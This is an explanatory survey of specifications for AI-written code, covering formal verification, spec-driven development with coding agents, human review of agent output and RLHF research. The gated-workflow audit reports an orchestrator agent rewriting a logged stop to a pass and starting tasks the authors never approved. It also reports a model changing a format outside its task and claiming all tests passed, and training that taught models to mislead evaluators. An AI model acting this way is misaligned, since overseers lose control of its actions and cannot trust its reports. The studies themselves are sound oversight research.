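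The two right-hand columns correspond to the two scores Lahiri recommends for generated specifications. A specification is sound for a set of tests if it accepts the correct output in each of them. Its completeness is the share of deliberately altered outputs it rejects. Software can calculate both before anyone writes the program. But a perfect score on a few tests does not prove a specification is right. If the four wrong outputs had not included [1, 2], the second postcondition would have scored as well as the third.

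Expert reviewers can miss flaws in a specification that automated scoring catches. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but automated scoring showed that a program could satisfy it by always returning an empty list, because it didn't require every shared element to be in the result. Across the evaluation, the scoring exposed three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that human labelling had missed.

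Lahiri's own postcondition for dropping repeated numbers has a similar weakness. It requires that a number be in the result if and only if it occurs exactly once in the input. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], it accepts the intended [1, 3, 4], but also [4, 3, 1] and [1, 1, 3, 4]. It still rules out the program that keeps a 2, which is what the example needs.

Incomplete postconditions can be useful for the same reason. In an experiment on Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects, language models generated postconditions from descriptions of the code. The postconditions caught one bug in eight, including some that an older tool, Daikon, had missed. Daikon infers rules from what a program does when it runs, so it may treat a bug as normal behaviour, whereas a description can specify what the program was supposed to do.

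A precondition that is too strong causes a less obvious problem. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for generating code with specifications, includes a problem in which a number *k* may be as large as the number of distinct values in a list. A model wrote a precondition that required *k* to be smaller. A program could then have a valid proof and still fail when the two were equal, because the proof only had to cover inputs that met the precondition.

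Some weakness in a specification is hard to avoid because users leave details out of their requests. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu et al., 2025) describes this using the set *U* of programs the user would accept and the set *S* of programs that satisfy the specification. A faithful translation of an incomplete request gives an *S* that contains all of *U* and some programs the user would reject. If the user asks for a file in a certain folder without saying who should own it, a program that assigns the file to the wrong owner is in *S* but not in *U*.

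Their system, Astrogator, has the user confirm a formal query in language close to English, then checks generated code against it. The query can use the user's own terms, which shortens the semantic distance. The code is in Ansible, a language for configuring computers, and its errors can be hard to see. For instance, installing the Python package NumPy takes different commands on different versions of Linux. On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. These figures measure how well the code matches the query, so they depend on the user having confirmed the right query. Users may confirm the wrong one, since the capture-the-flag players often approved rules that allowed a loss.

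### What a proof leaves to people

AI systems can now write proofs about much larger programs, and people do not have to trust the systems or read the proofs, because a small program called a proof checker tests whether every step follows from the rules of logic. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proof writing is one of the best uses for language models because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model must then try again. But the checker tests a proof only against the stated property. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that, as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make. They write for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of work.

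At worst, a verified program may have a specification that requires almost nothing of it. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, had Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for 164 short problems, ten times each, using a prompt from earlier research. Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, so the verifier checked basic properties such as whether the program would finish, but not whether its answer was right. The model was following the example in its prompt, which had no postcondition either.

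The researchers' own system requires every program to have a postcondition that refers to a separately written specification. Even so, 11% of its verified programs on one set of problems and 15% on another failed hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues show how this can happen, using a program that should return the largest number in a list. A specification with a name like "maximum is correct" might require only that the result not be negative, in which case a program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] passes.

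A narrow property can still be worth proving if readers know how narrow it is. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The work started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which run code on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes. A proof covers every input within its limits, including those a fuzz test doesn't try.

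EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out those limits. The proofs establish that each of 239 test programs will exit normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the test's author wrote into the code). The proof system Rocq's checker accepted them. The proofs assume that each program does one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

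Someone deciding whether to rely on one of these libraries has to compare those conditions with their own use of it. The proof does not cover an application that calls the library from several threads at once, or a function that none of the 239 programs reaches. Claude also patched bugs, and a proof about patched code does not protect someone still running the old version. The absence of crashes also does not mean that the output is correct. If one of the libraries had a function for removing duplicates that always returned an empty list, the proof would still succeed unless the fuzz test contained an assertion about the result.

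People have more to read when a proof covers more than the absence of crashes. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AI agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while other agents searched for proofs on their own. The checker for the proof language Lean accepted all of the resulting proofs, about 6.5 million lines.

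Those proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves. That is one line for every 250 lines of proof, but it would still fill 520 pages at 50 lines a page. The checker does not check whether these lines are correct, so an error in them could produce a valid proof of the wrong property, and a person would have to find the error.

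## Written specifications for coding agents

Few software teams write formal specifications like those behind the Signal proofs. Most use ordinary prose, increasingly written for a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and changes software over many steps. In spec-driven development, people and agents write the requirements, a plan and a list of tasks before the agent writes any code. In vibe coding, the usual alternative, the developer asks for something in a chat, looks at the result and asks for changes. This is quick, but it leaves the developer's intent scattered through a conversation that colleagues cannot review and the next agent will not see.

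Software engineers have argued for about fifty years that the specification should come first, but specifications took a lot of work to write and were soon out of date. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) attribute the idea's revival to the fact that specifications are now read by agents, which understand ordinary language and can help draft a specification in minutes. In *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, Breaux and Singhal (2026) expect that as agents make programming cheaper, engineers will spend more of their effort on stating requirements and checking results.

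### One feature from request to tasks

When a developer requests a feature in Kiro, a programming environment from Amazon, the agent drafts requirements, a design and a task list in turn, and the developer approves each document before the agent starts the next. Spec Kit, a free toolkit from GitHub that works with many agents, has a similar sequence that begins with a "constitution", a file of principles that apply to every change in the project.

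The requirements usually start with a user story, such as "As a parent, I want a reminder before an item is due, so that I have time to do it." The acceptance criteria below it are the conditions that the finished feature must meet. Developers can write these in the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS), which Alistair Mavin and colleagues published in 2009. EARS has five basic sentence patterns.

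| Pattern | Form | Criterion for the reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Always | The system shall … | 1. The app shall show due times in the user's current time zone. |
| Event | When …, the system shall … | 2. When an unfinished item is 30 minutes from its due time, the app shall show one reminder. |
| State | While …, the system shall … | 3. While the phone is in silent mode, the app shall show reminders without sound. |
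| Unwanted situation | If …, then the system shall … | 4. If the user has blocked notifications, then the app shall list missed reminders when it next opens. |
| Optional feature | Where …, the system shall … | 5. Where the user has connected a calendar, the app shall add due items to it. |

EARS sentences look like the restricted English of NASA's FRET, but FRET turns each sentence into a formula with one exact meaning. EARS standardises only the form of the sentence, and the agent has to interpret what it means.

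The second criterion does not cover an item that the user adds at 2:50 and that is due at 3:00, because the item is never 30 minutes from its due time. The developer has to decide whether the app should remind the user at once or not at all. The "when" pattern makes this gap easier to notice because it puts the trigger in writing, but a developer who skims the document will probably miss it.

Once the developer approves the requirements, the agent drafts the design. It might propose handing each reminder to the phone's own scheduler, so that reminders appear even when the app is closed. The agent then divides the work into tasks and gives the criteria that each one serves:

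1. Add a due time to every item (criterion 1).
2. Schedule the reminder, and cancel it if the user finishes the item early (criteria 2 and 3).
3. Build the list of missed reminders (criterion 4).
4. Connect the calendar (criterion 5).

The numbers let the developer check that every criterion has a task. Only then does the agent start to write code.

In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, Böckeler (2025), an engineer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, describes asking Kiro to fix a small bug. Kiro produced four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria, which Böckeler compared to cracking a nut with a sledgehammer.

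### What happens to the specification afterwards

Böckeler also distinguished three ways of working that are all called spec-driven development. They differ in what happens after the agent has built the feature. Suppose a few months later the developer wants the reminder to appear 60 minutes before the due time instead of 30.

| Way of working | What the team does with the specification | How the developer makes the change |
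|---|---|---|
| Spec-first | Uses it for one task | Writes a new specification for the change |
| Spec-anchored | Keeps it for as long as the feature exists | Edits the specification, then has the agent update the code |
| Spec-as-source | Treats it as the program's main source | Edits only the specification and generates the code again |

Böckeler tried Kiro and Spec Kit in September 2025 and considered both mostly spec-first. The tools have changed since. Agarwal and colleagues read their documentation in 2026 and found that Kiro now keeps one current specification for each feature, while Spec Kit lets the team choose. OpenSpec, another popular tool, keeps a current specification for each part of the system and a record of every past change.

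Spec-as-source is the most ambitious of the three. The company Tessl was experimenting with it in 2025, and its tool marked the generated code with a warning not to edit it. Böckeler generated code from the same specification several times and got different results, so she kept making the specification more precise. This reminded her of model-driven development, in which engineers generated programs from diagrams or special-purpose languages. That approach never caught on for business software, partly because it was too rigid. She feared that spec-as-source might be equally rigid and also unpredictable.

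### What practitioners report

Most early claims for spec-driven development came from companies that sell or publish the tools. In August 2026, Agarwal and colleagues released the first broad study of how people use it. They analysed 154 Reddit posts and comments, 99 of them relevant, and interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had made such tools. They also built SpecMine, a corpus of 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public GitHub repositories. Nearly all the files date from 2025 or later. The number of repositories overstates how many teams have adopted the practice, because one app-generating service created 13,749 of them. The researchers chose 266 repositories for closer analysis, all fairly popular and with a history of repeated work on their specifications.

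Most of the practitioners said that specifications made agents more reliable. They spent less time debugging and could leave an agent alone with larger tasks. But the models were improving over the same period, and the practitioners could not tell how much of the benefit came from the specifications. One team that had compared spec-driven development with direct prompting wrote on Reddit, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." Its spec-driven runs took about twice as long and used two to three times as many tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for.

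Specifications may help partly because writing them shows developers what they have not yet decided. Some interviewees discovered such gaps when they read the agent's draft, much as the developer of the reminders might notice the item due in ten minutes. This would narrow the gulf of envisioning, since people would work out what a good result contains before they see one. Agarwal and colleagues suggest testing this explanation with three groups of developers. One would write a specification and give it to the agent, another would write one but withhold it, and a third would write none. If the first two groups did equally well, writing the specification would matter more than giving it to the agent.

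Much of the effort that agents save in programming goes into planning and review instead. Several users found long, agent-written specifications tiring to read, and most read them only in part or had another agent review them. Those who read every specification in full usually worked in organisations where product managers and senior engineers reviewed them together. In the 266 repositories, 98.3% of specification files had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the line-by-line comments on them. People may also have discussed the files elsewhere, so these figures may understate how often a second person was involved.

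### Who the document is for

A specification for a coding agent has at least two readers. The agent needs enough detail to build the right thing, and the person who asked for the feature needs to see whether the document describes what they want. Toolmakers generally advise limiting a specification to what the software should do and explaining how to build it in a separate design or plan. Most of the users Agarwal and colleagues interviewed instead added technical detail to their specifications where they thought the agent was weak, or where it had no access to information such as how the company's internal systems report errors.

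The researchers had a language model judge 1,000 of the files from the repositories, and estimated from these that 77.6% of specifications there also contained implementation detail. In 58.2%, the detail filled a section or more. Spec Kit provides a separate file for the design and tells users to keep implementation detail out of the specification, yet 88% of its specifications had at least a section of it. While using Spec Kit, Böckeler was often unsure when she was supposed to start adding technical details.

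The reminder feature shows how this can make a specification harder for people to read. An agent might find the second criterion more useful if it read "ReminderScheduler shall add a row to the alerts table with fire_at set to due_at minus 1800." This version specifies which part of the program does the work and where to store the result. But the developer's colleague in charge of the product now has to know that 1800 is in seconds and equals half an hour. The semantic distance has grown because the sentence describes a change to a table rather than the reminder the colleague has in mind.

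It will also go out of date sooner. If a programmer renames ReminderScheduler, the sentence becomes wrong, but the original criterion is still right because users would notice no difference in the app. Among the specifications with implementation detail, 75% named things like classes, functions, file paths or library versions, which programmers often change while tidying code.

Specifications are meant to help people state what they want, but they can also give them another document to evaluate, and length makes this harder. The median requirements document in Kiro had 877 words and the median Spec Kit specification 1,286, not counting the plan and the tasks. Böckeler found Spec Kit's many files repetitive and said she would rather review code. *Practical Implementation Report on Introducing Spec-Driven Development Using AI Agents* (2026), an account of a university course, notes that spec-driven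 development demands more expertise than vibe coding because students have to understand and check what the agents write.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend separating the text by how long it should last. Behaviour would go in a specification that the team maintains, implementation detail in a section marked as belonging to a single change, and project-wide conventions in a shared instruction file that agents read at the start of every session. The owner could then concentrate on the specification, though somebody would still have to keep it current.

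### Drift and decay

Code and its specification can fail to match in two ways. If the specification sets a reminder for 30 minutes and the agent programs it for 60, Agarwal and colleagues call the error implementation drift. If the agent programs 30 minutes correctly, but the team later changes the code to 60 and forgets to update the document, the result is specification decay. In both cases, the document specifies 30 minutes and the app uses 60. An automatic test can reveal the mismatch, but someone who knows what the team wanted has to decide which is wrong.

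Most of the practitioners had seen code and specifications diverge, but nobody knows how common this is. Of the specification files in the 266 repositories, 81.5% had only one recorded commit (a saved set of changes). A single commit does not show that a file is out of date, because many of these files were records of one finished change that nobody was supposed to update, and some had lost their earlier history when a tool moved them to an archive. Measuring divergence would require comparing each specification with how the software behaves.

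Outdated documentation matters more when the reader is an agent, because an agent may act on a sentence that an experienced colleague would ignore. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI with shared instruction files in 40 projects, and found that the agents followed the outdated file in most of their choices. In one case, the existing code used a logging system, but the outdated file specified print statements. Claude Code typically used print anyway, though it pointed out the conflict in its final reply. After the researchers added one sentence stating that existing code takes precedence over documentation, the agents followed the code in about nine out of ten choices.

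That sentence works when the document has decayed, as it had in the experiment, but it would do harm after implementation drift. An agent that found 60 minutes in the code and 30 in the specification would keep the incorrect 60. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) proposes a different safeguard, a "drift gate" that checks the code against a specification the team keeps permanently. Such a gate can make a mismatch hard to ignore, but it doesn't determine whether to correct the code or the specification.

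### Better specifications and fewer bug fixes

In *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (October 2026), Claudino, Xing and colleagues examined whether the quality of the specifications matters. They scored the specifications, plans and tasks of 114 open-source repositories on ten dimensions, including whether the requirements were unambiguous, complete and verifiable, with up to 3 points for each dimension and a maximum of 30. They then derived 40 practices from the best examples.

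One practice is to state measurable limits. A network-monitoring project, for example, specified query results "within 5 seconds for networks up to 500 devices" rather than, say, "quickly". Another is to use binding words consistently. One of the 15 practitioners interviewed said their team writes "must" because an agent may treat "should" as optional. A majority of the 15 agreed with every practice, although one thought agents could now work out some of these details on their own.

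The researchers then compared the scores with the history and code of the repositories they could still analyse. The table gives medians.

| | Score of 18 or less | 19 to 22 | 23 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes as a share of commits | 20.4% | 20.0% | 11.8% |
| Contributors | 3 | 5.5 | 12.5 |
| Commits | 439 | 917.5 | 942 |
| Bugs per 1,000 lines, from automated analysis | 0.248 | 0.278 | 0.235 |

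The best-specified third devoted a much smaller share of its commits to fixing bugs than the worst-specified third, but it also had about four times as many contributors. Large teams have more reason to write good specifications because more people depend on them. Large teams may also have more reviewers and better tests, either of which could reduce bugs even if the specifications had no effect.

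A larger team can lower the share of bug fixes without preventing any bugs. If a project has 100 bug fixes among 500 commits, the share is 20%. If new contributors then add 350 commits of new features and the number of fixes stays the same, the share falls to 100 ÷ 850, or 11.8%. The measure also depends on how people label their work, because the researchers counted commits whose messages began with words such as "fix" or "bugfix". The automated code analysis found no significant difference in bugs between the best- and worst-specified groups, but it found less complex code in the best-specified group.

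Claudino and colleagues present these associations as hypotheses to test, and note that the number of contributors may affect the quality of the specifications. A firmer answer would require giving similar teams, or the same agent, specifications of different quality for the same work.

### Comparisons with plain prompting

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is an experiment in *Spec Kit Agents*. Taghavi and Bhavani (2026) gave an agent 32 features to add to five open-source projects. In one condition the agent went straight to the code, and in another it first wrote Spec Kit's specification, plan and task list. Claude Opus 4.6 rated the results from 1 to 5, with an average of 3.46 for going straight to code and 3.51 for the full workflow.

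That difference is tiny, and the researchers report no significance test for it. The full workflow also had a limit of 90 minutes, versus 40 for the direct approach, and it scored lower on two of the five projects. When the researchers added automatic checks of each document against the existing code, the score rose to 3.66, a significant improvement over the workflow without checks. In a small blind comparison of the two spec-driven versions, however, people chose the one without checks more often. It received 19 of 60 votes, the version with checks received 8, and 33 were ties.

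The experiment also left out human review, the step on which the method most depends. Software approved every plan automatically, so nobody read the documents, corrected them or discovered a forgotten case. The results suggest that, on these tasks, the agent benefited little from writing documents for itself.

*SpecFirst* (2026) found a clearer gain on a different kind of task, where an agent had to rebuild an existing program. When the agent described the program's behaviour in writing before coding, it passed between 6.9% and 21.3% more tests, depending on the model. The agent could find the right behaviour by running the original program, but it can't find out what a user wants from a feature that does not exist yet in the same way.

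*SWE-Proof* (2026) compares coding agents that write their own formal specifications with agents that are given correct ones. Without formal specifications, agents resolved 85.0% of a set of real problems in software projects. Asking them to write their own specifications and prove their code against them did not improve this rate, but giving them a correct specification raised it to between 94.0% and 96.2%, depending on the verification language. The correct specification contained information that the agents would otherwise have had to infer, so the improvement may have come more from that information than from the format, and a plain prompt with the same facts might also have helped.

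### An audit of a gated workflow

In the Spec Kit experiment, software automatically approved every plan. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) instead studied a workflow in which a person had to approve each stage. They examined the logs of nine features from seven of their own projects, run with Claude Code in September and October 2026. The features ranged from a numerical solver to revisions of technical books, and one was the paper itself.

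The authors approved a record of the main decision, then a specification, a plan and a list of tasks. At each stage, a reviewing agent checked the document against a fixed list of defects. A main agent, the orchestrator, then gave the tasks one by one to an executing agent that was allowed to change only the files listed in its task. After each block of tasks, the orchestrator compared the path, size and modification time of every file in the project folder with an earlier inventory. It was supposed to stop if it found a change that no task had declared. Almost all of these controls were written instructions, which the model itself had to carry out.

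The logs recorded approvals, file checks and departures from the plan. The surviving transcripts and records included 111 reports by the reviewing agent, covering 20 documents. For 15 of those documents, the first review found at least one problem serious enough to block the next stage. Common problems were technical claims without evidence, acceptance criteria that depended on opinion, and tests that nobody could run as written. Catching these problems before work starts is useful, but no independent person checked how many of the findings were right.

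The orchestrator flagged undeclared changes in 11 of the 247 file checks.

| Source of the change | Flagged checks | Times the check stopped the work |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud-synchronisation software | 6 | 3 |
| The orchestrator, mostly at the authors' request | 3 | 0 |
| A test command that rebuilt files | 1 | 0 |
| The executing agent, which ran an extra syntax check | 1 | 1 |

The executing agent's actions prompted only one of the four stops. The agent mostly kept to its files, but the study did not test it without the controls, so it cannot show whether the controls were the reason. Abdo and Brom designed the workflow, were its only users, and had Claude Code analyse logs that Claude Code had written.

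The check also could not detect changes to files outside the project folder, or a second change to a file that an earlier task was allowed to edit. The orchestrator recorded some undeclared changes as acceptable, and at least three times it took a new inventory that included changes made outside any task. Once, it logged a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to change the entry to a pass. The script altered the wrong row, so the stop remained in the log, but the orchestrator continued to the next block.

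Abdo and Brom suggest that ordinary software should run the checks and enforce the stops, so the model cannot override them. They have not tested this, but they cite another workflow in which an agent's loop ran 67 times although its prompt set a limit of 30.

The human approvals could fail too. During one book revision, the orchestrator asked the authors whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. They answered with a vague request to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The orchestrator took this as permission to replace the figures and added four tasks to the list they had approved. The reviewing agent reported that nobody had approved the new tasks. Within two minutes, the orchestrator edited the tasks and started the work without asking the authors, who later had it undo the replacement. If the software had required approval for every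 added task, the authors would have had a chance to object before the figures changed.

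## Checking a coding agent's work

Most research on AI-assisted programming is about how people can write better requests. In *Repair as Representational Work*, Sato (2026) argues that writing the request is easier than crossing the gulf of evaluation, where people have to work out what is wrong with the result and what to do about it.

Sato collected 18 public accounts, in English and Japanese, by people who were dissatisfied with an AI tool's output and tried to correct it. Thirteen of them were building software. For each account, Sato reconstructed what the person sent, what the tool returned and how the person judged it.

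### People who cannot read the code

One of these users, Sajor, had a background in graphic design and no knowledge of coding. She could specify changes to how her app looked, but when a function broke, she could only paste the error messages back into the tool, and she did not understand its explanations of its fixes. Developer friends reviewed the code. They suggested using descriptive class names, which she successfully passed on to the tool. They also said the styling was "inlined", or written into the individual elements of the page, but she could not act on this because she could not tell whether it meant a fault in the code or in the way she had uploaded it.

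Elgali kept exact records of his prompts across four tools but understood very little of the code the tools produced. He had required his app to store money as whole numbers, but a later version of the code dropped this rule. He noticed because fractional amounts appeared in the app.

Valko, who also said he had very little ability as a developer, failed seven times to get the tool to fix one defect. He succeeded when he asked it to analyse the whole problem and write a test to confirm the fix. When other corrections kept missing the part of the page he meant, he found that part with his browser's developer tools, which show the code behind each element, and pasted the code into his request.

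Stating a requirement and judging the result therefore seem to be separate skills. Elgali stated his requirements carefully but was weak at judging results. He still caught the error because it changed what the app displayed. Another user, Colban, asked for a service to send emails, and the tool also added a second login library. The change didn't show on the screen, and she couldn't read the code. The two libraries conflicted, and she had to rebuild the project.

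Sato uses the term "integration bottleneck" for cases where a person receives help but cannot act on it. Only two of the 18 accounts, Sajor's and Colban's, clearly qualify. In Norman's terms, both women perceived the help but could not interpret it.

So few cases can show that the problem exists but not how common it is. Sato did the main analysis alone and relied on users' own reports of what they couldn't do. A second analyst recoded six of the cases and agreed about including four. That analyst also put Valko at the opposite end of the skill scale, judging him by what he did rather than how he described himself. The selection may well understate the difficulty. Of the first 90 accounts Sato screened, 55 only summarised their revisions, and someone who can publish a step-by-step record of a repair probably understands it better than most people would.

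Elgali thought his rule was lost because the tool rewrote the code. Sato tested this explanation in 20 short chats with Claude Sonnet 5 and ChatGPT 5.5. Each chat began with a similar rule about money, followed by an unrelated request and then a request for the whole program. The rule survived in all 15 chats that gave a usable result, including seven in which the model had rewritten everything. With only 15 results, the true loss rate could still be as high as about 18%. The programs were also single short files, whereas the users had lost rules in long projects.

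Sato proposes a ledger of requirements that the user has confirmed, each stored with the check that confirmed it. If a later change broke a requirement, the tool would describe the effect in terms the user could observe, such as fractions of a cent in a price. Sato examined ten commercial mechanisms for storing instructions and, according to their documentation, none did this. Nobody has tested the ledger, and it would not have warned Colban about a library she had never thought to forbid.

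### Developers who can read the code

Professional developers can read an agent's code but may not have time to read it all. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed about 200 developers, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce. A little over half inspected diffs, which list the changed lines, and only 20% logged or audited the agent's actions.

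Reviewing this code also seems to take more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

Agents already do much of the reviewing on public software projects. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which a maintainer can accept or reject. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular projects, of which about 13,000 had a recorded review. Agents alone reviewed 59% of those, and people alone reviewed 10%. Maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment, so people may have looked at more of the pull requests than these figures suggest.

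People may also check less as they get used to agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewers' early and late decisions about agents' pull requests. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The change was associated with each reviewer's experience even after the researchers controlled for calendar date, so better agents are unlikely to explain all of it. Over the same period, approval of pull requests written by people fell. Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload is the most likely explanation. But reviewers may also have learned when to trust an agent, and a higher approval rate does not in itself mean more bad code got through.

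### When a mistake goes unnoticed

An unnoticed mistake matters more if later work depends on it. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured this using 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request is for a change that the project's developers once made, and the developers' tests, which the agent never sees, determine whether the agent succeeded.

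The agent handles each request in a new conversation, starting with the code as it stood after the previous request. Nobody tells it whether its earlier work passed. Cuadron and Gupta ran ten models this way and used additional experimental settings to separate the possible causes of failure.

| Setting | What the next request builds on |
|---|---|
| Autonomous | The agent's own code, whether right or wrong |
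| Human code | The developers' code, which passed the tests |
| Agent code | The agent's code, which passed the tests |
| Silent continuation | The agent's code, with a failure nobody has mentioned |
| Verified | The same, after one message that verification failed and one attempt at repair |

A chain counts as complete if the final code passes all the hidden tests. On average, the agents completed 51% of chains, and Claude Opus 5.5 did best at 67%. The paper contrasts this average with the 95% of requests that agents complete when they attempt them one at a time. Much of the difference arises because each chain combines 20 requests. If each request independently had a 95% chance of success, all 20 would succeed in 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of chains. The agents completed more than that because they sometimes repaired earlier errors.

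The other settings are better evidence that undetected mistakes do harm. Agents succeeded almost as often on their own verified code as on the developers' code, with an average difference of one percentage point. But after a single undetected failure, they failed the next request 18 points more often. Some of that increase arose because hard requests tend to come together, but when agents attempted the same requests on both versions, they failed 9 to 19 points more often on the faulty code than on the developers' code.

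In one of these failures, Claude Fable 5 broke an earlier requirement while trying to be helpful. The project, lkml, writes data out as text, and an early request specified that a name should be followed by a space and an opening brace. Two requests later, Fable 5 had to add a function for writing lists. It did so correctly, but two old visible tests failed because they expected a colon after the name. Fable 5 recognised that this was outside its task but added the colon anyway, and reported that all 87 tests passed. The original developers had updated those two tests, but the benchmark hid the updates, so the agent had misleading evidence. The other nine models nevertheless left the format alone on their first attempts. Fable 5 happened to restore the format three requests later.

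The agents usually submitted work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake. The benchmark's results may not carry over to other kinds of software, since many of the projects were small. Models wrote the requests, and people have not yet reviewed them all. Work that passes the hidden tests may still not satisfy a user.

### One message that something is wrong

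In the verified setting, the agent receives only a message that its last submission did not satisfy the request, and gets one chance to fix it. The table shows how often the fix worked when the message came in the same conversation, and how often the next request then failed.

| Model | Failures repaired | Next request failed after a repair | Next request failed without a repair | Next request failed after work that had passed |
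|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 45.4% | 5.1% | 28.2% | 4.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44.6% | 5.7% | 22.7% | 3.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 8.5% | 31.1% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.0% | 12.4% | 30.0% | 16.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 29.4% | 3.4% | 25.0% | 9.6% |

Repaired code was about as good a basis for further work as code that passed the first time. The requests that agents failed to repair were probably harder, so repair may not explain the whole difference between the middle columns.

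Sending the message after failed requests raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59% under the benchmark's normal rules, which start a new conversation for each request. The gains for individual models ranged from 1 to 22 points. But the repairs could also break working tests, and the share of chains in which this happened rose by 3 to 9 points.

More specific messages worked better. When the message named the failing tests, GPT-5.6 repaired 46% of its failures instead of 30%, and Kimi K3 improved by about as much. Repeating a message without the test names took about three rounds to reach the same repair rate. Similarly, in Sato's accounts, tools responded better to a condition the output could meet or fail than to a report that something was broken. Even Zimin, a development manager and the most technically skilled of Sato's users, once sent nine messages about a single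 defect, only one of which added new information.

Cuadron and Gupta also simulated a supervisor who sometimes rejects correct work. On 100 chains, GPT-6 Astra completed 49% without a supervisor and 64% with a perfect one. It also completed 64% when the supervisor rejected one in ten correct submissions, and 53% when it rejected half of them. An unsure user can therefore raise some false alarms and still improve the results. However, the simulated supervisor caught every real failure, and a person would miss some. Someone in Colban's position, for example, would have approved the change that added the second library.

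### Training on people's approval

Researchers in AI alignment face the same problem when they train a model. As models improve, people increasingly have to judge work they could not have produced themselves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to score well with the reward model. If people approve some kinds of wrong answer, the training rewards those answers too.

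Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but it starts with 0 as its best answer so far and replaces it only when it finds a larger number. It correctly returns 8 for [3, 8, 5] but wrongly returns 0 for [−4, −2]. A reviewer who tests it only on two lists of positive numbers will approve it. Training on that reviewer's approval would reward this program as much as a correct one.

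In an early experiment, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*) tested whether such training makes people worse at judging a model's answers. They trained small models on two tasks. In the first, the model answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. In the second, it wrote short programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

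For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbots' replies. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train one. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong judgements, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before and after training |
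|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' correctness, but people's approval rose by 6 to 14 points. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so the rise was not due to laziness. Before training, a wrong program typically failed an evaluator's first test, but afterwards some passed every test the evaluator wrote. These programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators had to rely more on tests.

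Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious faults in the training. The software cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward models never saw the passages. The model could therefore learn to sound convincing but could hardly learn to answer correctly. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model and a newer language model, and gave both the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had not improved in the original experiment.

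Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model or repeat the tests with people. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a tight limit on answer length may have encouraged dense code. The error rates in the table therefore describe how people judged those outputs, but they are weak evidence that ordinary training produces such outputs. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that training on users' feedback has had this effect in commercial systems.

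The programming result also depends on the gap between the reward and the real goal. When Wen and colleagues rewarded full correctness instead, the models misled people far less often. Better checks during training could make models less misleading, if someone can provide those checks.

### Help from a second model

One way to supply better checks is to have another model look for faults and let a person decide. This is a form of scalable oversight, which covers methods meant to let people evaluate AI output that is too difficult or expensive for experts to evaluate directly. In an influential 2022 version by Saunders and colleagues, models wrote critiques of summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working without them, according to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025).

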